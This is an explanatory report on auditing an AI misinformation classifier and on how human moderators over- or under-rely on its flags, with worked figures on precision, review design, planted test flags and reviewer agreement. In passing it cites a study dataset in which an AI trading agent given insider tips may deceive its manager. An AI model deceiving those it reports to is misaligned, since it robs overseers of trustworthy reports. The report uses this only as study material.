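In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) examined what TikTok shows people who search for information about breast cancer. They ran 84 queries from 30 new accounts in the United States and collected 9,020 results. Using one screenshot from each video, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano labelled 1,571 results as possible misinformation, or 21.8% of those about cancer.

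People labelled 50 items to test the model. They identified 19 as misinformation. The model flagged 16 of those and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 31. Its precision and recall were both 84%, but with so few items, the true value of either could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 97%. The model flagged 19 of the 50, or 38%, well above its rate in the study as a whole. The 50 were therefore probably not a simple random sample, and the precision figure may not apply to the rest of the items.

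The study's main finding is that the model flagged more than half of the cancer-related results for searches about alternative medicine, but about 6% to 7% for clinical searches and 3% to 4% for searches for other patients' stories. A false-alarm rate of 3 in 31 (nearly 10%) can't apply to the last two groups, because the model flagged a smaller share of their results than that. The rate must vary between kinds of search or be lower overall than it was in the 50 items. The gap between alternative medicine and the other searches is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact ratio and the low rates for the other searches are uncertain. Jamie and colleagues acknowledge that 50 items are too few to estimate the error rate for each kind of search.

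Two other models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, agreed with each other on 96% of a larger set of 386 items without human labels. On the 50 labelled items, though, each missed about a third of the misinformation. Agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy if they tend to miss the same posts.

The model classified 72% of the flagged results as unproven or alternative treatments, but nobody checked its categories, so there is no estimate of how often that classification was right.

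| | What people checked | What it can estimate | What it can't estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reisle and colleagues | 90 random entries and all 278 flagged ones | Precision, and recall very roughly | Accuracy on social media posts |
| Pessianzadeh and colleagues | 400 posts on which several models agreed | Precision where four models agree, and how well models handle clear cases | Precision or recall across Reddit, or how common misinformation is |
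| Jamie and colleagues | 50 items, for the presence of misinformation only | Rough overall agreement with people | Error rates by type of search, or the accuracy of categories |

### How to run a sound audit

A platform could avoid most of these problems with the following design:

1. **Define the question.** The auditors decide whether they are judging falsehood, a breach of the rules or both, and record separate answers. They also decide what counts as one item. *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of videos about reproductive health, tests models separately on whole videos and on single claims. A model could correctly flag a video and still be wrong about which claim in it was false.
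2. **Sample both groups at random.** The auditors draw some posts from the flags and more from the unflagged posts. They can take extra posts in a particular language or with scores just below the threshold, as long as they correct for this when they calculate the totals. They shouldn't choose posts according to whether models agree.
3. **Hide the machine's output.** Reviewers see the post and its context, but not the flag, score, category or explanation. Otherwise anchoring could pull their labels towards the model's. The platform also has to mix the two groups, because a reviewer who gets a batch made up only of flags will know what the model decided.
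4. **Use two reviewers and an adjudicator.** Two people label each post independently, and a more experienced person settles disagreements without seeing the machine's label. The platform keeps the original labels too, because they show how often qualified people disagree.
5. **Report ranges.** The results include confidence intervals, the number of posts that reviewers could not settle, and separate figures for any language or topic with enough posts.

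Blind review is especially important for unflagged posts. A reviewer who knows that the model cleared a post may check it less carefully, and any misinformation the reviewer misses would make the model's recall look higher than it is.

The design is practical if each judgment is quick. Two reviewers who each judge all 120 flagged and 470 unflagged posts would need about 98 hours in total at five minutes a post, plus the adjudicator's time. At an hour a post, which is still short for a difficult claim, they would need 1,180 hours. A platform could save time by having reviewers spend a few minutes on obvious cases, such as holiday photographs, and longer on posts that make a factual claim.

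To find out whether the model is more accurate than its moderators, the platform also needs ordinary moderators to label the same posts under their usual time limits, again without seeing the model's output. It then scores both against the adjudicated labels. Only the posts where one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. If the model alone is right on 30 posts and the moderators alone are right on 18, the model is ahead, but this difference could still be due to chance. The platform should also compare them by topic, because a model that is more accurate overall could still do worse than the moderators on satire.

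## Whether reviewers catch the flags that are wrong

Auditors label posts without seeing the model's output, but reviewers in an ordinary queue know that the model flagged each post. They may also see the model's score, category and explanation. This information can make them more accurate on some posts and less accurate on others, and a single accuracy figure may not show these effects.

### Two rates behind one accuracy figure

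Suppose the platform with 600 flags a day, 200 of them wrong, tests its reviewers with and without the model's verdict. When the platform hides the verdict by mixing flagged posts with others, reviewers overturn 60% of the wrong flags and uphold 85% of the right ones. When they see the verdict, they overturn only 40% of the wrong flags but uphold 95% of the right ones.

| | Verdict hidden | Verdict shown |
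|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags overturned, of 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Right flags upheld, of 400 | 340 | 380 |
| Correct decisions, of 600 | 460 | 460 |
| Wrong flags left standing | 80 | 120 |
| Right flags overturned | 60 | 20 |
| Overturn rate | 30% | 17% |

The reviewers are 77% accurate whether or not they see the verdict. But when they see it, another 40 accurate posts stay flagged as misinformation, and the reviewers clear 40 fewer posts that really are misinformation. Which result is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The overturn rate also falls by almost half when reviewers see the verdict, although the model hasn't changed.

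The same two rates show whether review is worth having at all. Compared with simply accepting every flag, it increases the number of correct decisions only if:

**share of flags that are wrong × share of wrong flags overturned > share of flags that are right × share of right flags overturned**

This condition gets harder to meet as models improve. If only 30 of the 600 flags were wrong, reviewers who saw the verdict would correct 12 of them and mistakenly overturn about 29 right ones. Reviewers who did not see it would correct 18 and mistakenly overturn about 86. At these rates, review adds more errors than it corrects once the model's precision passes about 89% with the verdict shown, or 80% with it hidden. A platform might still want review if it thinks wrongly removing a post is much worse than leaving misinformation up.

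### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, can cause two kinds of error, according to the review of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People commit errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not point it out. A moderator who upholds a wrong flag on an accurate post makes an error of commission. If a video contains two false claims and the model flags only one, a moderator who checks only that claim makes an error of omission.

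People can also rely on a system too little. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of 22 people checking data-driven news articles, 13 let the AI assess a claim first and then decided for themselves. Another participant stopped using the automatic checker for the rest of the session after its first verdict turned out to be wrong.

In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) found that participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

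People can underuse an AI and still fail to catch its mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 claims, and a reviewer agrees with it on 80 of those 90 and on 7 of the 10 it gets wrong. She has accepted most of the model's errors, and she has also rejected 10 of its correct answers. She gets 83 claims right, but would have gotten 90 by always agreeing.

### 3,957 items and 416 crowdworkers

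Shi and colleagues, whose routing results were disappointing, also measured how often people were right when a model was wrong. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 crowdworkers on 3,957 items in eight datasets. Two of the datasets test factual knowledge. In the others, people judged things like whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. None consists of social media posts. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers treated the most common answer as a committee's decision.

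Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. They often made different mistakes, with only the committees right on 12.7% of items and only Sonnet right on 15.5%. Always choosing the correct answer when just one of them was right would have raised the score to 78.0%. On seven of the eight datasets, the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Google's Gemini 3 Flash did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

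One set of items closely resembles a queue with wrong flags. In each, an AI trading agent that has received insider tips reports to its manager, and the judge decides whether the report is deceptive. The committees correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, and they made the opposite mistake on only two.

The researchers then tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet gave three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument but no confidence score. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit.

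| Committee accuracy | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| All items, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All items, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Items the model got wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change on items the model got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed when the committees had help, but they corrected far fewer of the models' errors. They corrected about 280 of Sonnet's mistakes with help, compared with about 500 without it.

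In one of the trading examples, the agent told its manager about the tips, and all three unassisted crowdworkers correctly judged the report honest. One of Sonnet's candidate answers included the argument that the report "attempts to obscure the true basis for the trade". All three people who saw this argument called the report deceptive, though they were less confident than the unassisted group.

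People often chose a wrong answer even when the right one was on the screen. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another of its candidates was right, only 11% of the people who chose a candidate picked the right one on the deception dataset, and 16% did on a dataset about which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. Nobody could see which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they can't simply have deferred to its ranking. The wrong answer may have come with the better argument, or the same features of the item may have misled both the people and the model.

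### The two factual datasets

Of the eight datasets, FACTS and CulturalBench are the closest to checking a factual claim in a post. FACTS consists of questions that usually require a web search, and CulturalBench asks people to mark proposed answers to questions about different cultures as true or false. The help had very different effects on the two datasets. These figures cover the 240 FACTS questions and 1,227 CulturalBench questions that the researchers kept for testing.

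| | FACTS | CulturalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet alone | 81.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemini alone | 89.2% | 67.0% |
| Committee without help | 80.4% | 71.0% |
| Committee with Sonnet's candidate answers | 53.3% | 71.6% |
| Committee with Gemini's smaller questions | 76.7% | 72.8% |

The fall from 80.4% to 53.3% on FACTS was probably due as much to the assistant as to the people. The models in the first two rows could search the web, but the versions that helped the crowdworkers could not, so Sonnet was suggesting answers from memory to questions it would normally have looked up. A platform could make the same mistake by giving reviewers explanations from a cheap model without search, even if a better model had produced the flags.

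On CulturalBench, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. The method was supposed to give people the parts of a task the model was unsure about, but they mostly reviewed its answers.

### How far to trust the fall in corrections

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons do not show whether the help caused these changes. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned people to conditions at random. The two kinds of help also came from different models, so any difference between them could be due to the method or the model. For most tasks, the instructions did not specify whether people could search the web.

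"Wrong" here refers to the answer each model gave when it worked alone. The suggestions people saw, especially on FACTS, may have been wrong even where the model with search was right.

Some of the reference labels were doubtful too. In one case, people seemed to have over-relied on the model's verdict that an AI agent had behaved suspiciously, but when the researchers read the transcript, they found the behaviour the model had described.

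Even so, the fall in corrections is probably real. If the assisted groups had simply been less skilled or less careful, they should have done worse on every kind of item, but they did better on the items the model got right.

How much accuracy falls when the AI is wrong seems to depend on the task and the form of help. When Xu and colleagues showed crowdworkers a model's two most likely answers, accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues likewise found no harm on items the AI got wrong when people saw its evidence but not its verdict.

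People and models made different mistakes, but routing questions between them mostly failed to take advantage of this, partly because the models' confidence was only a rough guide to their errors. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for the right one about 73% of the time and Gemini's about 68%, where 50% is chance. One router that used a threshold on Gemini's confidence sent people only 54 of 3,163 questions and captured 15 of the 418 available corrections.

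Routing did better on factual questions. Choosing between Sonnet and the unassisted committees based on their confidence added about five points on FACTS and 1.5 on CulturalBench. But this raised accuracy on FACTS to only about 86%, below the 89.2% Gemini scored alone.

### When a team does worse than its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. The review combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

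People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The shortfall was similar (g = −0.27) for tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as reviewers do when they uphold or overturn a flag.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from the same experiment illustrate this:

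| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, showing moderators the model's verdict could help on satire, which they may judge more accurately than the model, and hurt on medical claims that the model checks more accurately. This is only a rough guide, because results varied greatly between experiments and most of the work predates today's LLMs. Their review also measured only performance, so it doesn't show whether users should have the right to a human decision.

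### Whether crowdworker results carry over to professionals

Crowdworkers often have little at stake and earn more by working quickly, so they may defer to a machine more than professionals would. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this, listing nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find it among such experts reported much weaker evidence. But the studies are few, and the two groups also differed in how difficult their tasks were.

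Vaccaro and colleagues had far more data and found that the type of participant made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Both findings can be true, since experts could accept fewer wrong suggestions and still do worse than the AI alone.

Professionals also have trouble using AI predictions well. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded from a radiology experiment that cases should usually go either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help, unless people can learn to use its predictions better.

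Moderators and fact-checkers may also differ. One fact-checker interviewed for *Show Me the Work* recalled repeating the check about seven times as a story went through new drafts, and most said they did not decide a verdict alone. That process gives colleagues several chances to catch an error. A moderator who spends a few minutes on each post works in conditions more like a crowdworker's, though she knows the rules and the recurring rumours much better. A model's verdict therefore probably influences moderators too, but the size of the drop in Shi and colleagues' study is a poor estimate of how much.

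### Evidence from working reviewers

There seems to be little published evidence on how often trained moderators or fact-checkers catch wrong misinformation flags. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators over-relied on algorithmic suggestions and heavy workloads impaired their attention and judgment. In *Hybrid moderation in the newsroom* (2023), four moderators assessed a shuffled mix of comments without knowing which ones a model had recommended. But they were choosing good comments to feature, and the researchers did not test how seeing the recommendations would have affected them.

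*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) has more detailed measurements, taken from advertising. It examined the work of five in-house reviewers at Anoki, a company that generates short video ads for online shops. Models flag faults such as a garbled label, and the reviewers must accept or reject every flag.

On 60 ads, reviewers who saw the flags marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who later checked the same ads without the flags marked it wrong in 26%. One of them had reviewed the ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked it wrong in 57% of scenes with the flags and 19% without.

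The flags clearly changed what reviewers marked, but whether they made reviewers more accurate is uncertain. Reviewers accepted 75% of the product model's flags, but only 46% of its flags were right in a separate test with independent labels. If the model was equally precise on these ads, reviewers must have accepted more than half of its wrong flags. However, these ads probably had more faults than the test set, so a larger share of the flags would have been right.

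The same reviewers rejected 153 of 187 flags about mispronounced words, which they could check by listening to the ad. This suggests that people readily overturn wrong flags when checking is easy. A reviewer may need much longer to establish that a medical claim is true.

The study also has some evidence on workload, from the one reviewer who saw the ads both with and without flags. Without flags, this reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, and the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags, the share of marked scenes stayed between 50% and 61%. The flags may have kept the reviewer attentive, or the reviewer may have become less attentive and simply accepted them. This result is exploratory and comes from one person, so it can't show which explanation is right.

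Moderators could pay less attention on a platform whose model is rarely wrong. At 95% precision, a moderator who reads 100 flags a day would see about five wrong ones. Shi and colleagues cite older research on automation complacency, in which people under heavy workloads monitored a system least carefully when they trusted it most. A moderator could therefore get worse at catching errors as the model improves, though her overall accuracy might still rise.

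### Planted test items

A platform can directly measure how often moderators catch wrong flags by adding flags it knows to be wrong to the ordinary queue. It could use flagged posts that a blind audit had found to be accurate. The moderator reviews them like any other flag, and the platform records how many she overturns. The platform also needs to add flags it knows to be right, because otherwise a moderator who overturned everything would get a perfect score.

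Planting 100 wrong flags in each condition would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the invented queue. If a team overturns 60 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 50% to 69%, and if it overturns 40, the interval runs from about 31% to 50%. At five minutes per flag, each condition would take about eight hours to review.

Planting wrong flags can test whether moderators catch them, but realistic ones are hard to choose. If the errors are obvious, the team will look better than it is. If moderators recognise old posts, or see so many wrong flags that they become suspicious, they will behave differently from how they normally work. The planted flags should also cover different kinds of mistake. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people report illegal content with AI help, and each person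 encounters one planted error on such content. The AI may choose a legal provision that is nearly right, too broad or outside the relevant law. A platform testing its misinformation review could plant flags on a joke, on a true claim that sounds implausible, and on an accurate post in the wrong category.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the model's output. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research that found this reduces over-reliance. Shi and colleagues recommend testing it but did not test it themselves.

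People who decide first may still change their answer after seeing the AI's. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions and then saw two AI responses. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both, and even people who had been highly confident kept their own answer only 38.1% of the time. Most of this switching was sensible, since people were right on little more than a third of questions alone and on 81.7% with the AI responses. But a moderator who is right more often than the model could abandon good corrections in the same way.

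When a reviewer disagrees with the model, the platform could send the flag to an adjudicator instead of asking her to reconsider. Suppose reviewers judge 600 flags without seeing the model's verdict, at five minutes each, which takes 50 hours. They disagree with the model on 180 flags, of which 120 are wrong and 60 are right. An adjudicator spends ten minutes on each disagreement and decides 90% of them correctly. This adds 30 hours and raises the number of correct decisions from 460 to 502. The adjudicator doesn't see the 80 wrong flags that the reviewers accepted, so those errors remain.

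Adding reviewers helps only if they judge independently. If three people review every flag with the verdict hidden and make independent errors, they catch about 130 of the 200 wrong flags by majority vote and make about 505 correct decisions, but the review takes 150 hours. If all three see the verdict, they catch about 70 by majority vote, fewer than the 80 one reviewer would catch. This is because a reviewer who sees the verdict is more likely than not to accept a wrong flag, and taking a majority vote makes accepting it even more likely.

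Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, tested a system designed to reduce the work of panel review by predicting which cases moderators will disagree about and sending only those to a panel. Moderators who tried it on real cases resolved difficult ones more confidently, although confidence is not evidence that they were right.

Telling reviewers how accurate the model is would cost much less, provided the platform has already done an audit. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on detecting lies, people improved significantly on their initial judgments when they knew how accurate the AI was. Without that information, the improvement was not statistically significant. People who had the information also relied on the AI less, which helped them avoid losing accuracy. A moderator might therefore benefit from knowing that a third of the model's health flags are wrong,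 particularly if the platform updates the figure whenever it changes the model.

Giving reviewers more time is less promising. In Shi and colleagues' study, large increases in completion time did not consistently come with better accuracy. At Anoki, reviews took a median of 4.1 minutes with flags and 2.9 without. At $20 an hour, this raised the cost per ad from about $1.00 to $1.40. Reviewers who spent at least 4.1 minutes without flags still marked far fewer scenes than reviewers who saw flags.

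A platform could instead save money by sending only some cases to reviewers. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost no benefit beyond that of automating the confident cases.

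## Whether reviewers change categories consistently

A reviewer who correctly upholds a flag may still move the post to another category. That change can determine which refutation a user sees or which specialist gets the next similar post. It may also become training data, so a platform needs to know whether its reviewers would make the same change again.

Consistency can mean three things. Two reviewers who see the same post should choose the same category. One reviewer who sees it again a month later should repeat her earlier choice. And near-identical posts should end up in the same category, whoever reviews them. A team can do well on one of these and badly on the others. If one reviewer always files the garlic-water post under "health" and her colleague always files it under "repurposed media", both are consistent over time, but they never agree, and each copy of the post ends up in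 whichever category the reviewer on shift prefers.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose these two reviewers independently sort 100 flagged posts into the two categories.

| | Second reviewer: health | Second reviewer: repurposed media | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: health | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| First reviewer: repurposed media | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 70 posts, or 70%. But if both had tossed a coin for every post, they would have agreed on about 50%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

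**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance) = (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are commonly called "fair" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more reviewers.

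Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead, and it still works when some reviewers have skipped some posts:

**alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − (0.30 ÷ 0.50) = 0.40**

The two measures give almost the same answer here, apart from a small adjustment that alpha makes for sample size.

Kappa can mislead when a category is rare. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of 100 posts, one of which is hate speech. If one person finds it and the other marks all 100 as harmless, they agree on 99% of posts, but their kappa is 0. A platform should therefore report raw agreement and the number of posts alongside kappa.

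Agreement between reviewers should also be reported for each category, because a single average can hide large differences. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), people labelling tweets had an average kappa of 0.71 for adult content and only 0.25 for scams.

### A table of category changes

Kappa measures how much reviewers disagree but not what they disagree about. For that, a platform can compare the category the model assigned with the one the reviewer recorded. Suppose reviewers uphold 400 of the day's 600 flags and record these categories:

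| Model's category | Reviewer: health | Reviewer: repurposed media | Reviewer: conspiracy theory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 150 | 40 | 10 | 200 |
| Repurposed media | 4 | 90 | 6 | 100 |
| Conspiracy theory | 12 | 8 | 80 | 100 |

Reviewers changed 80 of the 400 categories, and half of those changes were from "health" to "repurposed media". Only four posts moved the other way. This imbalance suggests that the model and the reviewers follow different rules. Perhaps the model categorizes posts by the subject of the caption, while reviewers give priority to an old photograph. The changes between "health" and "conspiracy theory" are more even, with 10 in one direction and 12 in the other, so the boundary between those two categories may be unclear.

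The platform should then split the table by reviewer. If one person made 35 of the 40 changes from "health" to "repurposed media", the pattern is one reviewer's habit rather than a team rule. The table also can't show which category is correct, so the platform needs reference labels from people who did not see the model's category.

Comparing the table from month to month can help to distinguish a difficult boundary between categories from careless work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels for the tone of political texts in Setswana, a southern African language. In every batch, the labellers most often confused "negative" with "neutral", probably because political language in Setswana is often indirect. In later batches, kappa fell because confusion rose between all the labels, which the study attributes to faults in the process,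 including "autopilot labelling". A platform would need a clearer rule to address the first pattern, and shorter shifts or a check on individual reviewers to address the second.

### How much people disagree without a suggestion

The closest studies measure how well people agree when they choose labels themselves, rather than how they change a model's suggestions. The best direct evidence would be a log of the categories a model suggested for misinformation posts and what reviewers changed them to.

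Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, sorted English-language Community Notes by topic. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini proposed 118 topics from a sample of notes, and the researchers merged them into 60 categories. Four people then labelled 201 notes each, with three of them labelling every note. Agreement was low, so the researchers merged the categories again.

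| | 60 categories | 42 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.338 | 0.431 |
| Notes on which all three people agreed | 17.9% | 28.7% |
| Notes on which the majority matched the LLM's category | 36.2% | 45.9% |

Even with 42 categories, all three people agreed on fewer than three notes in ten. Some of the mismatch with the LLM may come from notes on which the three people each chose a different category, so the mismatch doesn't show that the LLM was wrong on more than half of the notes. A platform that treated one person's choice as correct would train its model on labels that two colleagues would often dispute.

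Merging categories improves agreement partly because it removes distinctions. The researchers combined "Vaccine & drug misinformation" with "Health & medical misinformation", so two people who had disagreed about which applied would now agree. That is harmless if the platform treats both kinds of post alike, but a platform that sends vaccine claims to a specialist needs the distinction.

People also disagree when there are only two labels. In *Identifying Misinformation About Unproven Cancer Treatments on Social Media* (Fridman, Boyles and colleagues, 2025), two researchers independently labeled 1,064 posts from X as misinformation or not. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68. If the two labels were about equally common, they disagreed on roughly 16% of the posts, or 170. The researchers had a written definition and a narrow subject, and they could discuss every disagreement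 afterwards, which a moderator with a long queue usually can't do.

Other datasets for checking claims have similar agreement figures. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2024) cites a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 for FEVER, a large general dataset, and a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for SciFact, which covers scientific claims and used expert labellers. The labellers judged whether evidence supported a claim rather than choosing a topic, so these figures may overstate how much reviewers agree on categories.

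Agreement can also change when the team changes. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced people labelled whether posts were stigmatising and agreed fully on 62% of items. In the next round, with one new member, full agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two returning members. On a platform, a new reviewer like this could suddenly increase the number of category changes even if the posts and the model stayed the same.

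Practice on shared posts may help reviewers agree. In the hate speech study used for the kappa example, pairs of people from Myanmar independently labelled the same 100 posts a day. Their average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% over four days. The study had no comparison group, so easier posts in the later batches could explain some of the rise.

### The same reviewer, and the same rumour

To measure a reviewer's consistency over time, a platform has to have the reviewer label some posts twice. Cook and colleagues did this with six final-year computer science students, who compared posts on X with known false claims about the war in Ukraine. For each post, a student decided whether it repeated the false claim, debunked it or did neither. Every student labelled 240 posts that nobody else saw and, after a two-week break, relabelled 120 of them. Pairs of students also labelled a separate set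 of posts in common.

The researchers combined the two kinds of agreement into a reliability score:

**reliability = ½ × agreement with her own earlier labels + ½ × average agreement with other people**

They rescaled the scores to average 1. The six students' scores ranged from 0.94 to 1.11, so none was much less reliable than the rest.

Both halves of the score are useful. A reviewer who repeats her own choices but often disagrees with colleagues probably follows a different rule, which a conversation could fix. A reviewer who contradicts herself may be tired or guessing, or the category may be too vague for anyone to apply reliably. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that checking self-consistency is especially valuable on subjective tasks, where people can reasonably disagree with each other but should still be consistent in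 their own judgments.

A platform could measure consistency across similar posts by grouping near-copies, such as the garlic-water caption on differently cropped photographs, and calculating how often reviewers put two posts from the same group in the same category. It would have to exclude copies where its software automatically applied an earlier decision, because those always match.

### Overlapping categories, changing rules and forms with one answer

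Many inconsistent corrections come from the category scheme, not the reviewers. The 42 categories in Mohammadi and colleagues' scheme, like TikTok's, mix subjects with kinds of problem. A note on the garlic-water post could reasonably go under "Health & medicine", "Misinformation about events" (which includes footage from the wrong place) or "Content accuracy" (a general category for factual errors).

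Instructions can also leave out a detail that a decision depends on. Cook and colleagues give the example of a false claim that mosques stayed open during the COVID lockdown while churches had to close. If a post mentions only the churches, reviewers will call it misinformation if they think the false part is about churches, but not if they think it is about mosques. More practice won't resolve this disagreement unless the instructions specify which part is false.

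Rules also change during the work. Fridman and colleagues first counted a post as misinformation if it promoted an unproven cancer treatment. As they read more posts, they expanded the definition to include unproven methods of prevention and mixtures of true and false information. If a platform added a rule in March, February's posts would keep their labels from the old rule unless somebody reviewed them again. A model trained on both months would then learn from contradictory examples.

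Some category changes are easy to apply to old labels. Software can convert every earlier label if a platform merges "vaccines" into "health", but a person or a model has to look at the old posts again if the platform splits "health" into "vaccines" and "other health".

If a form accepts only one category, reviewers have to discard information when an item fits several. In *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact assessed 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation for several kinds of harm, including public health, financial loss and social unrest. It found that 46 of them could have at least one specific consequence, and its figures add up to 58 potential consequences. A form with one answer would have lost at least 12 of those. Two reviewers who recognised the same harms could also have chosen different ones and appeared to disagree.

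Mohammadi and colleagues addressed this problem by letting the LLM assign a second category when a note clearly belonged to two. A platform could go further and ask reviewers two questions, one about the subject of a post and one about the technique. Both reviewers of the garlic-water post could then answer "health" and "repurposed media".

Longer forms may lead people to stop making corrections that take effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,784 American crowdworkers to different versions of a task in which they checked suggested carbon-emissions figures against tables from company reports. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. Performance bonuses made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation.

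The same incentive exists in a moderation queue, although reading a number from a table is far more objective than choosing a category. If reviewers can uphold "health" with one click but must choose a new category and write a reason to change it, those in a hurry will leave some wrong categories unchanged. The platform therefore can't treat an unchanged category as evidence that the reviewer agreed with it.

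### Labels that move towards the model's

Reviewers in an ordinary queue usually start from the model's category. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the most detailed test of how this affects people's labels. In the study, 410 crowdworkers produced over 7,000 annotations by assigning themes to quotations from recorded community conversations. This was subjective annotation rather than misinformation review, and no fact-checker's verdict could settle who was right.

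The main experiment used 200 quotations from discussions in New York about COVID-19, vaccines and community services. People chose from 20 labels, such as "Vaccine hesitancy: Mistrust or Skepticism", and could give a quotation several labels or none. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. The researchers compared it with three kinds of assistance:

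- **A text list:** GPT-4's labels appeared under the quotation as "Suggested tags".
- **A text list with disclosure:** the same labels appeared as "Suggested tags from AI".
- **Highlighted answers:** the form opened with GPT-4's labels already highlighted.

The researchers repeated the first kind with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and again with 200 quotations from conversations in Boston.

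| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| Overlap between GPT-4's labels and the majority's | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| Overlap when all five people had to agree | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The groups that saw suggestions took longer, though some or all of the extra time may have gone to rating the suggestions. They generally felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed hidden check questions about as often as the unassisted group. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not noticeably change how helpful they found them.

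The last row of the table matters most for a platform that scores its model against reviewers' decisions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but its F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 because people had moved their labels towards GPT-4's. For the label "Health Education & Support", F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Llama's average score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people who had seen its suggestions supplied the reference labels.

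The suggestions also changed how common one motive for getting vaccinated seemed. Without help, the majority applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to only four quotations, making it the rarest of the listed motives. With GPT-4's text suggestions, they applied it to 19, and it tied for second most common. A platform that used assisted labels to track its most common kinds of misinformation could see a similar change, even if what users posted stayed the same.

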